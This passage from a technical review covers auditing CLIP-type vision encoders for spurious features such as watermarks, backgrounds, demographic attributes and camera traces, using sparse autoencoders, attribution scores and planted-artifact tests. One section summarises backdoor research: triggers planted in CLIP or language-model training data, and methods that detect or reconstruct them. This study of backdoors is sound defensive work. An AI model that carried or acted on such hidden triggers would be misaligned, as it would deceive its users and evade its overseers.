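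To decide whether a feature is a target, the program uses the feature's activation map as a mask. It measures the cosine similarity P between the image and the class name in the original image, in a version with the masked region removed, and in a version with only that region left. Averaged over the images of the class, this gives two ratios:

- necessity = P(original) / P(region removed)
- sufficiency = P(only the region) / P(original)

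The alignment score is the average of the two ratios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a sea turtle on a beach has a similarity of 0.28 with "sea turtle". Removing the shell lowers this to 0.20, and the shell alone gives 0.26, so the shell's alignment score is (1.40 + 0.93) / 2 = 1.16. Removing the sand gives 0.27, and the sand alone gives 0.18, so the sand's score is 0.84. A feature is a target if its score is far enough above the average for the class, so the shell would probably qualify and the sand would not.

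Next, the program averages each context feature's activation over all images in the class. A feature counts as a bias if this average is at least one standard deviation above the mean of the class's context features. GPT-4o, a multimodal model, writes a short description of every feature for human readers, but the sorting doesn't use these descriptions.

However, the sorting depends on CLIP. If CLIP strongly associates a logo with garbage trucks, an image of the logo alone will have a high similarity with "garbage truck", and the program may classify the logo as a target. This mistake becomes more likely the more CLIP relies on a spurious feature. A property that is common throughout the dataset can also count as a bias, because the threshold for biases compares a feature with other features in the same class, not with its own activation in other classes.

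Choi and Lim tested the program on datasets with known spurious features. In Waterbirds, for example, it took the features it had classified as biases for one kind of bird and retrieved the ten test images of the other kind that activated them most. All ten had the expected background. It also scored 100% on CelebA, and between 73% and 74% on three versions of NICO++, a harder test on which the best earlier method reached 60% to 67%. The top ten images are usually right, but these scores don't measure how many other images with the same background the feature misses.

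In ImageNet, about 75% of the photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. The program also found associations that nobody had annotated, including necklaces with mannequins and bridegrooms with East Asian settings. In SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, ice rinks were associated with New York City. Across ImageNet, SUN397 and a food dataset, the program listed an average of 2.45 bias features per class.

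These associations are in the datasets, but a classifier trained on them need not rely on every one. To look for signs of reliance, Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test images into four groups, according to whether the target and bias features were more or less active than usual for the class, and measured the accuracy of 34 existing classifiers on each group. Accuracy was lowest when both kinds of feature were weak. Among images with strong target features, it tended to be lower when the bias features were weak. Classifiers that use the background would show this pattern, but photographs without the usual background may also be harder for other reasons, such as the animal being partly hidden.

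### Demographic attributes

Goh and colleagues found CLIP neurons that combined terrorism with Islam and immigration with Mexico. Recent work looks for demographic attributes in SAEs, usually to remove them. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, using face photographs from the FairFace dataset. They used demographic labels to search for relevant features, but not to train the SAEs.

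To find a feature for women, for example, the researchers kept features that were active on at least 90% of the images labeled female and dropped any that also reached 90% for men. From the rest, they took the one with the highest average activation on the images of women. This method found features for gender, age and race whose top images mostly showed the expected group. The rule is loose, because a feature active on 91% of the images of women and 89% of those of men would pass, so one has to check the top images to see whether a feature is specific to one group.

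Many of the features were not specific to one attribute. Of 25 age features in CLIP ViT-B/16, 40% favored one gender, which An and colleagues link to the uneven gender balance within FairFace's age groups. When they trained an SAE on CelebA instead, the top images for a "female" feature also shared a hairstyle. Hair and gender are correlated in CelebA, so the SAE could have merged them, as Chanin and colleagues found in artificial data.

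The selected features also held only part of the information about gender. With those features set to zero, a classifier could still predict gender from the SAE's reconstruction with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 95.9% from the original vector. An and colleagues suggest that the remaining information is spread over different features in different images. If so, no single feature would reveal it.

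*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses SAEs to reduce bias and tests its method on CelebA and FairFace. It selects features using the weights of the SAE's first layer, which determine when a feature activates.

### Camera and file traces

Inspection works worst for properties that people can't see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* trained linear probes to predict how each image had been taken and processed. On ImageNet, probes on CLIP-type encoders could predict the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy.

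Camera predictions are harder to interpret because people photograph different things with different cameras. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each image, enough to prevent the encoders from recognizing the subject. Probes on every CLIP-type encoder still picked the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. In a separate test on uncovered images, the researchers checked whether an image's ten nearest neighbors came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). For CLIP ViT-L/14, 70% did, compared with 54% for DINOv2.

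These traces can affect image search results. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one picture of each to search for the other. The encoders succeeded less often when the competing images came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced this sensitivity to the training data. They took about 40 million captioned web images with camera information and grouped the captions into 6,238 topics. Some topics had distinctive camera settings. Pictures of football, for example, were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. An encoder can therefore use the traces a lens leaves in an image to help match the image with its caption.

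To test this explanation, they trained new encoders with CLIP's objective on three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the correlation between topics and camera settings was weaker than usual, normal, or stronger than usual. They repeated the image search with the pairs of photographs. Stronger correlations consistently made the success rate depend more on whether the competing images came from the same type of camera as the query. The correlation's effect on how well a probe could predict the camera settings was less clear.

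All these results depended on knowing the images' camera or file settings, and none came from inspecting a dictionary. If an SAE did learn a feature for long focal lengths, the feature's top images might mostly show football, and both a captioning model and a human inspector would probably label it "football". If the top images showed many different subjects, an inspector might dismiss the feature as meaningless.

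The dictionary might not have a separate feature for each setting, either. Stojnić and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of ImageNet with JPEG settings tied to the classes. Probes on these networks became better at predicting JPEG settings, resizing and camera manufacturer, which suggests that the networks had learned to represent low-level traces in general. An auditor could look for such features by recompressing images and recording which activations change, but would first have to suspect that compression matters.

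### Estimating what inspection misses

The table lists the main finds by type, along with the information that each search required.

| Type | Source | Network | What the search needed | Reported finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text | Goh and colleagues | Four CLIP models | People looking at top images | Neurons for a thing and its written name |
| Printed text | Liu and colleagues | CLIP vision transformers | Images with pasted text | Heads dominated by text features |
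| Watermarks | Bykov and colleagues | Three ImageNet networks | A share of units to flag, people looking at synthetic images | 7 units |
| White backgrounds | Bykov and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | The same | 1 unit |
| Backgrounds and objects | Choi and Lim | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Class labels | 2.45 features per class on average |
| Demographic attributes | An and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Demographic labels | Features for gender, age and race, including 25 for age |
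| Camera and file traces | *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* | 47 encoders | Known settings | 12 properties probed, no dictionary features |

The counts of spurious features found don't give success rates, because nobody knows how many such features these encoders represent. The counts also depend on where the researchers stopped looking. In DenseNet-121, DORA missed the Latin-text unit when it flagged 1% of the layer but found it at 3.5%, and there may be other spurious units further down the ranking.

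To estimate how often a search misses a property, researchers need images where they already know where it appears. Choi and Lim used six annotated datasets to test how well SAE features detect known attributes. For each attribute, they used the annotations to choose the best feature and activation threshold, then calculated the F1 score on new images. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections.

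| Attributes | F1 |
|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 |
| Actions | 0.78 |
| Backgrounds in Waterbirds | 0.78 |
| Textures | 0.57 |
| Emotions | 0.55 |

Even the best feature for a texture or an emotion was therefore an unreliable detector. An auditor looking for an unknown artifact has no annotations for choosing the feature or the threshold, so these scores probably overstate how well the auditor would do. They also don't cover artifacts that have no feature of their own in the dictionary.

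## Measuring which features contribute to a prediction

Inspection can show that CLIP has a dictionary feature for watermarks or beaches, but a classifier may not use that feature. Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. Dreyer and colleagues developed an attribution score for SAE features in CLIP and used it to search for features that contribute to predictions they shouldn't affect.

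### Activation times gradient

The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to set its activation to zero, recompute the similarity between the image and the text, and see how much it has changed. Doing this separately for every active feature takes a lot of computation, so Dreyer and colleagues estimate the change from the gradient. If y is the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, and a is the feature's activation, the contribution is

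R = y − y(with a = 0) ≈ a × ∂y/∂a.

The derivative ∂y/∂a is the rate at which the similarity rises as the feature becomes more active. Multiplying it by the activation assumes that this rate stays constant as the activation falls to zero. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the features.

The dictionary sits after CLIP's last layer, so only the normalization step and the final matrix come between a feature and the embedding. This allowed Dreyer and colleagues to derive a formula for the score. If the constant that the normalization step adds is small enough to ignore, then

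R ≈ s × [cos(p, t) − cos(p, x) × cos(x, t)].

Here x is the image embedding, t is the text embedding, and p is the feature's direction after applying the normalization and the final matrix. The factor s is the length of the feature's contribution to the embedding, relative to the length of the whole embedding, so s is zero if the feature is inactive.

The term cos(p, t) is the logit lens, a method from language model research that compares a direction with an output. Discover-then-Name uses much the same comparison to choose its labels. The logit lens gives a feature the same score for every image, including images where the feature is inactive.

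The subtracted term is there because cosine similarity depends on the embedding's direction, not its length. A feature that matches the image well but the text poorly turns the embedding away from the text, so its contribution is negative.

The following table shows invented numbers for a photograph whose similarity with "garbage truck" is 0.25. The last column gives the exact change in similarity when the feature is set to zero.

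| Feature | s | cos(p, t) | cos(p, x) | Estimated contribution | Exact contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| Logo | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Street | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.030 | −0.025 |
| Dumpster | 0 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For the logo feature, the estimate is 0.1 × (0.35 − 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.030. The logit lens ranks the dumpster feature first, although it isn't active in this photograph. Attribution ranks the truck feature first and the logo feature second. The street feature contributes as much to the embedding's length as the truck feature does, but removing it would make the photograph more similar to "garbage truck". The estimates are close for the logo and a quarter too low for the truck, because the similarity does not change at a constant rate.

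To explain why CLIP chose one class over another, an auditor needs the difference between a feature's attributions for the two classes. If the logo also adds 0.025 to the similarity with "fire engine", it favors "garbage truck" by only 0.005. OpenAI researchers used such a difference to study misbehavior in a language model. They compared 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 features whose attributions differed most. They then tested separately whether each feature caused the misaligned behavior.

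### Deleting and restoring features

To test the score, Dreyer and colleagues ranked the features of CLIP ViT-L/14 by their estimated contribution to the similarity between an image and its class name. They then set the top ten to zero, one after another. The better the ranking, the faster the similarity should fall. They did this with a separate ranking for each image and again with one average ranking per class. In a third test, called insertion, they started with every feature at zero and restored the features in order of rank. They used 50 images from each of the first 100 ImageNet classes, all of which are animals, and compared six ways of ranking:

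- activation times gradient
- activation times the logit lens
- the logit lens alone
- activation alone
- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten steps between zero and the full activation
- a random order of the active features

Dreyer and colleagues report that activation times gradient did best in all three tests, but its advantage in the two deletion tests was small. In those tests, where a lower area under the curve is better, activation times the logit lens scored 16.6 and 17.5, integrated gradients scored 16.9 and 17.7, and activation times gradient was in the same range. The logit lens alone scored 20.0 in both, and a random order scored more than 25.

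Most of the improvement over the logit lens therefore comes from taking the activation into account. The garbage-truck example suggests why the subtracted term adds so little in deletion. Without that term, multiplying s by the logit lens gives 0.09 for the truck, 0.035 for the logo and 0.015 for the street, so the first two features to delete don't change. In insertion, activation times the logit lens often did worse than the gradient methods. Dreyer and colleagues think this is because interactions between features matter more when only a few are active. Integrated gradients generally did best when many features were deleted, but the method takes about ten times as much computation.

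Ranking features by activation alone worked poorly. In the two largest models, the first step of the curves suggested that a highly active feature may contribute nothing to the similarity, or even reduce it. This is evidence that a feature can be prominent in CLIP's representation of an image without supporting the prediction.

An average ranking also depends on the images used to calculate it. When Dreyer and colleagues used 500 random images instead of images from the class, the logit lens did better than every other method. A goldfish feature, for example, is probably inactive in almost all random photographs, so its average attribution would be close to zero even if it is essential for recognizing goldfish. An auditor who has no images of a class may therefore do better with the logit lens.

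These tests show that the score predicts well what happens when features are set to zero. They don't show that a feature represents what its label names. Because they measure similarity with the correct class, they also don't show how often deleting a feature would change the predicted class.

### Relevant features with no matching word

Dreyer and colleagues propose two ways to search for unwanted features. One is to select features that have high attribution but whose top images match none of the expected words. They had already used this idea to find the palm-tree and watermark neurons for "ox" in a ResNet-50.

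In their search of CLIP ViT-L/14, however, they used activation as a stand-in for attribution. They selected features whose activation averaged above 3.0 on their top 20 images and that matched none of the ImageNet-21k class names well. These included features for watermarks, image captions, car logos, electronics brands, and the letter O or the digit zero. Activation has the advantage of not depending on a particular text prompt, but the deletion tests showed that a highly active feature does not necessarily contribute to a prediction. The search is therefore good evidence that CLIP encodes watermarks but only weak evidence that they affect its predictions.

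Favoring strong activations makes the results easier to interpret, since the top images of strongly active features tend to have more in common. Features that were active on more images showed the same pattern, though less strongly. This goes against the common assumption that rarely active features are easier to interpret. Rare artifacts may therefore be among the hardest features for an auditor to recognize.

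The search can also overlook a feature when its label matches its top images but not what the feature detects. For example, a watermark feature may be labeled "kitchen" because most of its top images match that word.

### Features that contribute more than usual

The other search looks for features whose contribution is unusually large for the class that CLIP predicts. Dreyer and colleagues ran it on ViT-B/16 with a fifth of ImageNet's training images, as follows:

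1. For each class, calculate every feature's attribution on about 200 images of the class, and record the mean and standard deviation.
2. Find images from other classes that are nevertheless very similar to the class name. The cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations below the average similarity for true images of the class.
3. On these images, calculate how many standard deviations each feature's attribution lies above its mean for the class.
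4. Flag features that are more than three standard deviations above the mean and have at least ten nonzero activations.
5. Inspect the flagged features by hand.

ImageNet's "kite" class, for example, is a bird. Suppose that a feature for toy kites has an average attribution of 0.001 on photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.003. If its attribution on a photograph of a toy kite is 0.04, that is 13 standard deviations above the mean, and the search flags the feature.

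The search produced 232 failure cases, which the researchers sorted into four types. The examples come from the code page of Dreyer and colleagues.

| Type | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | "Jaguar" (animal or car), "kite" (bird or toy) |
| Compound nouns | 78 | "Cabbage butterfly", "Egyptian cat" |
| Printed text | 21 | Logos, lettering |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | Beavers and water, fish and fishermen |

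About two thirds of the cases are problems with the class name. A photograph of a toy kite does show a kite, and the word "kite" alone doesn't specify the bird that the user meant. Only the last two types, 78 cases, involve features that would count as spurious in an audit of the encoder. Dreyer and colleagues built a test set from these cases and added 50 spurious correlations from earlier research on ImageNet. It is unclear from their paper whether the 57 include these additions. They also do not report how many flagged features they rejected during the inspection, so the search's false-alarm rate is unknown.

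The rule works best for features that are rare within the class. Suppose that a logo appears on a share q of the garbage trucks, that its feature contributes the same amount r whenever it is present, and that it contributes nothing otherwise. The mean attribution is then qr and the standard deviation is r√(q(1 − q)). If the logo appears on a bus and again contributes r, its attribution is

√((1 − q) / q)

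standard deviations above the mean. With the logo on 5% of the trucks, this is 4.4, and the search flags the feature. With the logo on 20% of them it is 2, and the search misses it. In this simple case, the rule finds only features that appear in fewer than 10% of the class's images. A more common feature has to contribute more strongly outside the class than within it. Yet a cue that appears in much of a class is exactly what a classifier is likely to learn, so an auditor shouldn't treat a clean result as reassuring.

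### Text prompts and linear classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues also used the failure cases to compare zero-shot classification with linear classifiers. For each case, they computed the AUC to measure how well each method's score separated true images of the class from the misleading ones.

The linear classifiers probably did better on ambiguous words because a classifier trained on photographs of the bird can learn which kind of kite the class means. The same training can also lead it to associate beavers with water, which may be why text prompts were more robust to spurious correlations. Larger CLIP models did better throughout.

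The researchers had found the cases by looking for images that misled ViT-B/16 with text prompts, which put text prompts at a disadvantage. On the other hand, the 50 added correlations came from research on ImageNet, the source of the linear classifiers' training images. The classifiers might also have behaved differently with more training images, since they learned from ImageNet's test set, which has only 50 per class.

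The researchers then checked whether better wording would help. They compared the short class name with ImageNet's full name, which often includes synonyms, and with an average over three templates, such as "an image of a" followed by the name. The table shows the change in AUC in percentage points, with standard errors.

| Type | Full name | Templates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 13.5 ± 2.8 | 2.0 ± 3.2 | 15.1 ± 2.8 |
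| Compound nouns | 6.0 ± 2.0 | −0.1 ± 2.2 | 5.5 ± 2.1 |
| Printed text | 6.8 ± 3.8 | 6.3 ± 3.3 | 11.7 ± 3.3 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.1 ± 1.1 | −0.2 ± 1.1 | −0.5 ± 1.2 |

Full names helped considerably with ambiguous words, and the combination helped with printed text. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt reduces the influence of a few printed letters. Nothing they tried affected spurious correlations, so a developer who finds that CLIP associates beavers with water can't expect to fix this by rewriting the prompt.

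### Red coloring in skin-lesion images

The clearest evidence that attribution can find a feature that matters to a prediction comes from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish melanoma from other lesions, using the model's embeddings of 3,629 melanoma images and 4,000 others. They trained the SAE on a larger collection of skin images from the same archive.

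Two of the features with the highest attributions for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink hue in the background. On average they accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output. These shares are modest, and attribution alone could not show whether the color would affect many diagnoses.

The researchers therefore changed the images. They doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum, and ran the classifier again.

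| Images | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, red added |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The classifier missed about two in five melanomas, up from about one in five. It also got more of the other lesions right, so its accuracy averaged over the two classes fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, and someone who looked only at that average could easily have missed the increase in missed melanomas.

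The test shows that the classifier uses red coloring, but it is less specific than the feature's description. Doubling the red value changes the lesion as well as the background, and it brightens the picture. It may also change many other dictionary features, so the test doesn't prove that the two red features caused the errors.

To make the classifier less dependent on the color, the researchers used one of the red features to find a direction in the embedding space. They took images of other lesions where the feature was strongly active (above 2.5) and images where it was weakly active or inactive (below 1.0), and subtracted the average embedding of the second set from that of the first. While training a new classifier, they shifted each embedding by a random amount along this direction, by up to a quarter of its length either way. These shifts were unrelated to the diagnosis, which made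 redness less useful for predicting it.

Adding red to the images then lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points (standard error 2.0), compared with 20.6 points (standard error 2.1) before. Larger random shifts reduced the effect further. This supports the idea that the original classifier relied on something the feature had captured.

It is less certain that redness was entirely spurious. In the new classifier, the feature counted slightly in favor of melanoma instead of against it. Dreyer and colleagues note that this would be medically valid if the color belonged to the lesion, since some melanomas are pink or red. A feature for red hue can't distinguish a red lesion from a red background, so a dermatologist would need to check the images before a developer decided to suppress the feature.

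### From attribution to cause

In the skin-lesion study, attribution suggested a possible cause, and the edited images gave stronger evidence for it. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, also recommend using attribution first and then running a test. They argue that high attribution alone can't confirm a hypothesis about a model, and they built a tool that lets users change a feature's activation and see how the prediction changes. In one of their examples, WhyLesion-CLIP misclassified an image of a melanoma to which someone had added the word "regular". A feature for printed text had the highest attribution for the error, and setting that feature to zero restored the correct prediction.

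Labarta and colleagues also watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use the tool, first with attributions only. At that stage, one participant reported very high trust in the explanations because they were consistent with the image and the prediction, though an explanation can be consistent with both and still be wrong. Seven of the eight valued the example images for each feature, while four found the text labels confusing. Seven eventually recognized that printed text was causing one set of errors, and all eight recognized a gender bias in another. Both cues were plainly visible in the images, so the study provides little evidence of how people would do with a subtle artifact such as image compression.

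The gradient estimate is most reliable in the last layer, where only a normalization step and a matrix remain. But an analysis restricted to that layer can't show how an earlier layer processed a logo or which image patches supplied the evidence. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) combines feature activations and gradients for individual patches, using SAEs trained on the token vectors inside the network. In earlier layers, though, a feature's effect passes through more attention heads and MLPs, so a linear estimate is likely to be less accurate.

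No attribution formula can correct a misleading dictionary or label. Suppose an SAE represents garbage trucks and their logos with a single feature, labeled "garbage truck". That feature would have a high attribution on a photograph of a garbage truck, and an auditor would think the classifier was using the right evidence, even if most of the contribution came from the logo.

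## Tests with planted artifacts and controlled image changes

Researchers need a test with a known answer in order to count the spurious features that inspection and attribution miss. They can plant an artifact and check whether a search finds it, or change one property of an image and check whether the right dictionary features respond.

### Where to plant an artifact

The easiest place to plant an artifact is in the test images, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with truck logos and Hufe and colleagues did with pasted words. Such a test shows how an existing encoder reacts to the artifact. But the encoder may never have learned to associate that artifact with a subject, so the test doesn't show whether a search would find associations the encoder did learn.

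Researchers can also plant the cue in the training data of a classifier built on the encoder, for example by adding a watermark to 98% of the images in one class. The watermark then predicts the class, so the classifier may learn to rely on it, and researchers can measure whether it does. This is a good test of attribution methods, but because the encoder is frozen, it can't show how well a dictionary captures a correlation the encoder learned in its own training.

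Researchers can test an SAE on synthetic activations, without using images. They add known directions together to make artificial vectors, as Chanin and colleagues did to study merging, and check whether the SAE recovers those directions. Because the researchers choose how the properties combine, a good result may not carry over to a real encoder.

Planting the cue in the encoder's own training data comes closest to a real audit, because the encoder learns the cue along with everything else and the dictionary may or may not have a feature for it. No published study appears to have trained CLIP on data with a planted cue and then searched for the cue with a sparse dictionary.

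### Backdoors in CLIP and language models

The closest work on CLIP studies backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give an answer chosen by an attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) plants triggers in CLIP's training data and uses outlier detection to look for the altered examples. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model. It distinguished clean image encoders from ones with a planted noise pattern, triangle or piece of text. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses TextSpan to compare attention heads after clean and backdoored fine-tuning. The trigger substantially changed the concepts in the heads only after backdoored fine-tuning.

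Researchers have used SAEs to search for planted triggers in language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models trained to switch from English to another language after certain trigger words. Individual SAE features often detected the trigger almost perfectly, especially when the SAE's training data contained extra examples of it. But how accurately a feature detected the trigger poorly predicted whether it caused the switch.

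*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) trains an SAE on the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, so the dictionary describes only what fine-tuning changed. A developer who adapts CLIP to medical images could use the same method to look for cues that the adaptation introduced.

Backdoors are an imperfect substitute for spurious features. A backdoor trigger usually appears in few images and nearly always determines the prediction, while a beach or a logo may appear in many images of a class and change only a few predictions. A method that finds triggers could therefore still miss ordinary spurious features.

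### Watermarks in 20 ImageNet networks

An early test with planted artifacts used only test images. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) made four watermarked copies of a set of 998 ImageNet photographs, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals. Each watermark was a random string of seven characters in a random position.

For each class score and each unit in the layer before it, they calculated the AUC, A, for separating watermarked images from clean ones. Their measure of sensitivity was

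d = max(A, 1 − A).

An AUC of 0.05 counts as much as one of 0.95, because a unit that reliably switches off when a watermark is present can also be used to detect watermarks.

Across 20 networks trained on ImageNet, Chinese watermarks changed the class scores much more than watermarks in other scripts did. All the watermarks had the same font size and random placement, so the mere presence of an overlay can't explain the difference. The classes most sensitive to the other scripts included "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is legitimate evidence. The classes most sensitive to Chinese characters included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", several of which DORA's synthetic images had already suggested. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese watermarks.

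Bykov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which transparent Chinese watermarks lowered ImageNet accuracy by 10.6% on average, so the watermarks evidently changed some predictions, not only class scores.

They also tested whether the sensitive units affect new classifiers. They froze a DenseNet-161 and used its units to train a linear classifier on a different set of images, leaving out the units most sensitive to Chinese watermarks. Leaving out 0.5% of the units made the new classifier much less sensitive to the watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% did not significantly reduce its accuracy. Ranking the units this way is possible only if someone already suspects watermarks. None of the 20 networks was a CLIP model.

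### Collages of known objects

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested whether dictionaries recover known objects. They made 12 sets of 2,000 collages, each collage showing four objects from a fixed collection of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They passed the collages through a vision model and trained a dictionary on its activations, with exactly as many features as there were objects. The score for object j is

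accuracy = max over i and λ of P[(zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ],

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, λ is a threshold, and yⱼ records whether the object is present. In other words, the score is the accuracy of the best single feature at its best threshold.

On SigLIP, the average accuracy was 82.9% for a TopK SAE and 81.3% for SAEs with an L1 penalty or JumpReLU. Part of this accuracy is easy to get, because a feature that is never active is right 80% of the time when a collage shows four different objects out of 20, each equally common. With nine objects, it is right 56% of the time. The archetypal SAE, which builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations, did much better, at 96.0%.

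The collages' simplicity makes the results clear, but also makes the test unlike an audit. The objects are all prominent, while a watermark may be faint and may appear mostly with one subject. Fel and colleagues also knew how many features the dictionary needed, and used the correct answers to pick the best feature for each object. Klotz and colleagues note that the collages are less visually rich than real scenes, which may make them unsuitable for testing larger SAEs.

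### Image pairs that differ in one property

Klotz and colleagues built a more realistic test from edited photographs. Their synCUB dataset contains 2,933 pairs of bird images in which one attribute changes, such as a breast pattern from solid to spotted. An image-editing model changes the original photograph, using a second photograph as a reference for the new attribute. The synCOCO dataset contains 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which the model removed every object of one type, such as umbrellas. It has no added objects because many, such as a car in a living room, would look implausible.

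The editing model often failed. For synCOCO, the researchers used a classifier to check whether the object was gone, then reviewed the 2,504 pairs that passed by hand. They rejected 36.1% of these, mostly because part of the object remained. For synCUB, they reviewed only the pairs that the classifier had flagged. In a blind check of 150 unflagged pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so about a tenth of the unreviewed pairs are probably faulty. An auditor who generates image pairs automatically can expect similar problems.

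### Matching features to annotations

Before using the pairs, Klotz and colleagues had to decide which dictionary features represent each attribute. They did this with the original photographs, which people had annotated. Because a dictionary can split an attribute over several features, they matched each attribute to a small group:

1. Start with all the images that have the attribute.
2. Choose the feature whose active images best match this set. The recommended version favors features with few false detections over features that cover many images.
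3. Remove the images on which the chosen feature is active from the set.
4. Return to step 2, but stop after three features or when another feature would not improve the group's F1 score. The group counts as active if any of its features is.

Suppose ten images have watermarks, six of which are corner logos. One feature is active only on those six images, so its F1 is 0.75. A second feature is active on the other four and on one clean image. Together, the two features detect all ten watermarked images with one false positive, for an F1 of 0.95.

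On real annotations, groups of features consistently did better than single features, but they still scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings. The features therefore recovered only part of the available information about the attributes.

Larger dictionaries have an advantage in this comparison because they are more likely to contain a feature that matches an attribute by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

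### The perturbation score

A feature can match an attribute without representing it. Klotz and colleagues found an example in a group of images for "sports ball". The four images that most activated the matched feature all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. If the feature responds to tennis in general, it will stay active when the ball disappears.

The image pairs test for this. Let G be the group of features matched to an attribute, and let a(G) be 1 if any feature in the group is active and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the change is

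δ = a(G) on the edited image − a(G) on the original.

The researchers average δ over all pairs, separately for the attributes they added and the ones they removed. The perturbation score, which they call TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose the features for added attributes switch on in 60% of the pairs and off in 5%, so Δ_add is 0.55. The features for removed attributes switch off in 50% and on in 10%, so Δ_rem is −0.40. The score is 0.95, out of a maximum of 2. The maximum is 1 for synCOCO, which has only removals. A change in activation strength affects the score only if a feature switches on or off.

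To check their measures, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The perturbation score fell to nearly zero for both, and the matching score also fell clearly. Three existing measures were less reliable:

- The monosemanticity score barely distinguished the three cases.
- FMS, which tests how well a feature's activation predicts an attribute, distinguished them on the everyday scenes but not on the birds.
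- CKNNA, which measures whether images keep the same nearest neighbors, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

The CKNNA result makes sense because a random transformation can preserve the distances between images without separating any concepts. The comparison is a little unfair because it averages the monosemanticity score over a whole dictionary, and the score's developers designed it for individual features.

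### Larger dictionaries

The perturbation and matching scores also change differently with dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14. For TopK SAEs on birds, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but the perturbation score peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, both scores rose at first. In the largest dictionaries, the perturbation score fell for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, although their features still matched the annotations well.

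This pattern had exceptions. On everyday scenes, Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048 features, though their scores were lower overall. JumpReLU SAEs were fairly stable on birds. The declines were mostly milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP. Across all SAEs trained on CLIP, the matching and perturbation scores correlated positively on birds, but on everyday scenes the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

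The training data may explain part of the decline. The researchers trained the SAEs only on the bird or scene collections. On birds, reconstruction got worse as BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries grew, which they interpret as overfitting. Their recommendation of moderate dictionary sizes may therefore not apply to a dictionary trained on millions of varied images.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether features reacted to changes in other attributes. The group of features matched to an unedited attribute switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, and faulty edits may account for some of the switching. But an auditor could easily misread the result if a watermark feature switched on or off in a fifth of cases when someone edited a bird's breast.

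Purple underparts are rare in the bird photographs, and none of the four top images for the matched features showed them, so a rare artifact might also lack a usable feature. Because the method starts from annotations, it never tests features that match no annotated attribute. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of these untested features represent backgrounds or low-level properties, which an auditor would want to find.

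The same kind of test would work for spurious features if each pair contained one image with a watermark and one without. It would show whether the supposed watermark features respond to watermarks, though not whether a classifier uses them.

### When a search finds a different artifact

Images with a planted cue may also contain artifacts that the researchers don't know about. Delzer and Bender (2026) encountered this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* while comparing ways to correct biased classifiers. Most of these methods require knowing which images contain the spurious feature. To identify those images, they used SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which makes a heatmap of the evidence for each prediction and groups images with similar heatmaps. Ideally, each group corresponds to one way the classifier reaches its answer.

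In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling. Every image had a watermark, which was opaque in 98% of the smiling images and in only 2% of the others. The classifier relied on the watermark's opacity. Its average accuracy over the four combinations of smile and opacity was 51.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 7.3%. The table shows how well SpRAy identified the two rare groups, using counts calculated from the accuracies Delzer and Bender report.

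| Rare group | True size | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not smiling, opaque watermark | 10 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Smiling, transparent watermark | 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

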